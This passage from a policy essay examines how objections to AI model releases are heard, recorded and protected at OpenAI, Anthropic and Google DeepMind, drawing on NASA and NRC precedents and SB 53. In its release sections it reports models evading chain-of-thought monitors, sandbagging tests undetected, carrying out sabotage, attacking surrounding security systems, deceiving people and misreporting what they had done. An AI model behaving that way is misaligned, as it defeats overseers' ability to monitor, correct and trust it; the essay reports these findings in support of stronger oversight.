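The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) notes that earlier reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found fear of retaliation at the agency.

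Later surveys are harder to interpret. The NRC reported in 2014 that only 15% of its employees would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* says that only 15% would be willing. The Union probably reversed the figure, since the NRC was reporting its own survey. The Union also reports that 53% of staff thought their co-workers would not use the process for refusing to concur. People may overstate their own courage in surveys, and the small number of actual cases, two or three a year, suggests that they do.

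The people who had filed objections were much more negative. A former manager of the programmes studied retaliation at the NRC, using 2013 and 2016 surveys of employees who had used the differing opinion process. Everyone who answered in 2016 reported being left out of work activities and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. That could be only a few people, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* claims only that at least one worker felt this way. Someone who has lost an argument may also blame the objection for a setback that had other causes. But colleagues hear about such cases, and a few are enough to discourage others from objecting.

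Rank may explain much of the contrast with O'Connor and Scolese. NASA expected its chief safety officer to judge whether a flight was safe, so voting no was part of his job. An NRC engineer who files an objection does something most colleagues never do. This supports the six rules' requirement that every listed reviewer write a statement on every release. Harrison's comparison with other organisations also suggests making differing opinions more visible, since the FDA's staff survey results improved after it did so.

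### Faster reviews

Slow reviews discourage objectors and frustrate everyone else. The NRC used to take 59 working days to resolve a refusal to concur, and it aimed to settle a differing professional opinion within 135, a target it sometimes missed. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 days for refusals to concur and 11–21 days for differing professional opinions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who review a dissent will now work on it full time until they finish. They will also rank each dissent by its importance to safety and put more effort into the serious ones, an approach the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) supported.

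The NRC's head of operations, Mike King, says the reviews will be just as thorough. Two trials of the new process averaged 7.5 days, but they don't show whether the reviewers missed anything. Congress and the White House had pressed the agency to work faster, so it has reason to call the change a success.

Whenever a reviewer dissents from publishing a model's weights, an AI company could require a review by an independent panel that includes one person the dissenter has chosen. A review of 11 to 15 working days could fit into most release schedules. Ranking dissents is riskier. A company can reasonably use a ranking to decide how many people investigate an objection, but not to decide whether the board sees it, because Mulloy also thought the argument about the O-rings was too minor to report to his superiors.

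## Have objections inside AI companies been heard, recorded and protected?

NASA's launch certificates and the NRC's published case files show who objected to a decision and how the argument ended. AI companies publish hardly anything similar. Most of what outsiders know about their release disputes comes from former directors, people who have just lost their jobs, journalists and court testimony.

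### OpenAI's safety reviews in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, said in a podcast in May 2024 that the company released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board, and that directors learned about it on Twitter. She said Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't judge how well those processes worked. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers didn't think the launch needed the board's attention, but it also shows that insiders can badly misjudge which releases will matter.

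Other disputes concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review powerful models before release. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, describes several in *The Optimist* (2025). In the winter of 2022, Hagey writes, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

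Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had reviewed it. Hagey reports that OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned the test. Microsoft denied the story when *The New York Times* asked about it in 2024, then confirmed that it had run the test without the review. The stories about Altman's statements rest on Hagey's sources and have no such confirmation.

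OpenAI says none of this was why the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the company and concluded that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted for the dismissal, testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a long memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also testified that much of the memo's evidence came from Murati and that he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved.

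This was a very bad way to handle an objection, because the directors got a secret memo containing secondhand claims and the person it accused had no chance to correct them before the board acted. Toner's request for proof worked much better, because there was an approval record to check. But a director had to suspect something before asking, so under the six rules the board gets the whole file automatically.

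### Testing against a launch date

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. Nobody has published a written objection from that week, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers asked for more time or only complained afterwards.

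Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future, more powerful AI, resigned the same month. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". The disagreement became public only when he left, and it was about priorities in general, so it is not recorded as a dissent from any particular release.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), with Altman as one of its four directors (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left it that September and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI also said that September that the committee could delay a launch, and the company's 2025 agreements with the attorneys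 general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee could halt one.

Obsolete also found that OpenAI would not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), apart from its chair, Sandhini Agarwal. A former employee told the publication that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Employees who don't know what the company promised can't report a breach of the promise or argue that it was too weak.

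In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had earlier released Deep Research, which it did class as a frontier model, weeks before publishing its safety report. GPT-4.1 is an example of the labelling loophole described earlier, because OpenAI decided which of its models counted as frontier models.

### Who released Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and then concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

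The evidence for release was substantial. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

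A cautious reviewer could still have objected based on the same numbers. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past a model with a 91.5% refusal rate at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of monitoring besides refusals, so the real figure could be far lower, but somebody had to judge whether those layers were enough.

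OpenAI hasn't said who approved Astra's release, and its announcements use "we" throughout. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee decides, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI's leaders approved Astra and the committee chose not to stop it. But the announcements don't mention a committee vote or meeting about the model, so the claim that the SSC cleared Astra is an inference from its powers.

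OpenAI also didn't publish the SAG's recommendation or say whether anyone disagreed with it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the SSC on 9 September, six days after the release, so he can't have voted on the release as a member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but outsiders can't yet assess how the SSC handled the release.

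OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI added that Astra had mostly done these things when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

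That is a much fuller disclosure than most companies give, but it doesn't say whether the people who studied the problem thought the release should wait, as a dissent would. One of them was Tomek Korbak, who had worked on finding the cause of the decline and lost his job a month later. In their letter, he and two colleagues urged companies not to go ahead with developments that make models still harder to monitor, but the letter doesn't say that any of them had opposed releasing Astra.

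### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and didn't accurately tell people what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described to journalists a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and stopping it from giving up too easily.

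Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made it, what the SAG recommended, or whether the SSC took part. The announcement came the day before the company's developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome, so safety evidence can stop a launch at OpenAI. But this launch was easier to refuse than some, because customers could keep using the first Astra. Deception is also a commercial problem as well as a safety one, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its work.

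Some staff may have thought the refusal was a mistake. The people on a signatory's list should also be able to dissent from a refusal, because a company that records only arguments for caution will never find out how many safe models it blocks.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Time* reported in 2024 that in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic's Dario Amodei decided to hold back the first version of Claude for more safety testing. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at Anthropic argued for release.

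The clearest published objection to an Anthropic model came from outside the company. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even internally, because it found that the model deceived people so often. Anthropic included this advice in the system card when it launched the finished model. It explained that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that later training had largely fixed the problem. Readers got the objection and the reply together, as a board would under the six rules. But Apollo had objected to a version that Anthropic didn't release, so publishing the advice was less awkward than publishing an objection to the released model would have been.

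Kobie reports that Anthropic also refused to release Claude Mythos to the public and offered it only to approved organisations. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions, but no internal comments on this one have become public.

Like Leike, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, in his case about the race to build more powerful AI, in September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with very different views on AI behind the same legislation. The New York City Council then invited him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A recorded dissent would probably reach far fewer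 people, but an employee can object many times and resign only once. Coxon's resignation was also about the direction of the whole industry, so it gave Anthropic's board no specific decision to reconsider.

There is even less public evidence about Google DeepMind. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and Obsolete noted in mid-April that Google still hadn't published one. Google had called the release experimental, and it published a short model card soon after Obsolete's report. Google did not name the person who decided to launch before publishing a safety report, and no internal objection has become public. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's safety staff agreed with the launch, objected privately or had no chance to object.

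### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, two days after its president signed the White House accord on AI safety. All three worked on safety and alignment. On 8 October they published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, and OpenAI replied the next day.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after a thorough investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it gave no further details.

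Korbak, a researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. Balesni, another researcher, was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He says that directors and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke "too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral about the case.

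Wang's case was about an email. An executive had given Wang access to an inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The letter also denies that the three leaked a story about new model designs to The Information. It mentions a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and says nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

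The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but according to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and the company was still writing its policies during it. Dated copies of the policies and the investigator's findings could largely settle this. OpenAI has published neither, possibly for good privacy reasons, but until an independent person reads them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the dismissals were fair.

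On either account, these dismissals were not for written dissent from a release, but they bear on the proposal because other employees may have concluded that objecting was risky. Korbak and colleagues claim that the people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. This is the impression of three people with a grievance, and no survey supports it. It is still quite plausible, because even employees who were only unsure whether OpenAI punished dissent would have had reason to be more careful.

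There had already been plenty of open disagreement. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees in July signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which asked the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much less risky than being the only reviewer who objects to a launch.

The three asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They sent these requests to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Those bodies have the standing to examine the dismissals, but neither OpenAI's public reply nor the researchers' letter says whether the bodies took part in them. Supporters of the six rules should want to require board approval for dismissing anyone entitled to object. The board's role in such a dismissal would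 then at least be clear.

### The missing risk tiers

A complaint from outside OpenAI concerned the company's written promises rather than its treatment of staff. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains the allegation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contain no tiers.

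OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, but the framework has no category for loss of control, which is the Midas Project's main complaint.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, but the claim that this is a violation is still an allegation. OpenAI tested Astra for sabotage and for evading its monitors, so it would be unfair to say the company ignored loss of control altogether. It may also have assigned tiers without publishing them, although SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. California's attorney general enforces the law and would have to ask a court for any penalty.

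The Midas Project based its complaint on two public documents, which it compared and found that something was missing, so it needed no inside information. Arguing that OpenAI had put Astra in the wrong tier would have been far harder, because it would have required the test results and the expertise to dispute OpenAI's judgment.

### Why a breach is easier to report than a bad decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report suspected breaches, as described earlier. OpenAI does this through its Raising Concerns policy, which bans retaliation.

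OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to loosen contracts that kept former employees quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. It has since promised in its policy that such clauses won't stop people from raising these concerns or revealing that the clauses exist.

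SB 53 adds legal rights, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, the company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief directors every quarter.

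| | What an employee can raise | Who receives it | Does it cover a bad decision that broke no rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | Suspected breaches of its policy | The company, with quarterly updates to the board | No |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy | Suspected violations, and concerns about how the framework works in practice | The company | In part |
| SB 53 | Breaches of the Act, or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
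| The six rules | Any objection to a release decision | The signatory and the board | Yes |

An employee who reports a breach claims that the company did something its rules forbid. An investigator can check this against the facts, even months later, and usually doesn't need to know who reported it. But an employee may also think a decision is wrong when everyone has followed the rules. OpenAI's rule, for example, is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the chief executive reads the evidence and concludes in good faith that they do, an employee who disagrees has no breach to report. An investigator could find that the company had followed its procedure and close the case without anybody answering the objection.

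The dispute over data loss at Halden, the invented company, involved no broken rule. SB 53 wouldn't have helped either. The freight company lost $240,000, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The law gives dissenters some protection when they warn of the gravest dangers. Suppose a head of biological testing writes to the chief executive that a model could help somebody start an epidemic. That dissent could count as a protected disclosure, because the chief executive has authority over the employee. It's less clear whether a 1% chance of an epidemic is a "substantial" danger, and reviewers shouldn't have to guess how a court would rule before they object. The law might not protect the head of customer operations at all, because that job may not include assessing catastrophic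 risks.

The two also differ in timing. A monthly update is reasonable for an investigation into a past breach, but Halden went from first evidence to signature in 13 days. Even a fast, fair investigation of the cybersecurity chief's objection would have finished after customers had the model.

SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, either. A reviewer who sends METR a dissent therefore can't count on the Act's protection, and may also be breaking the company's confidentiality rules. A company that wants outside evaluators to hear dissents from its staff should state, before testing begins, which evaluators may receive them and which details the reviewer must remove first.
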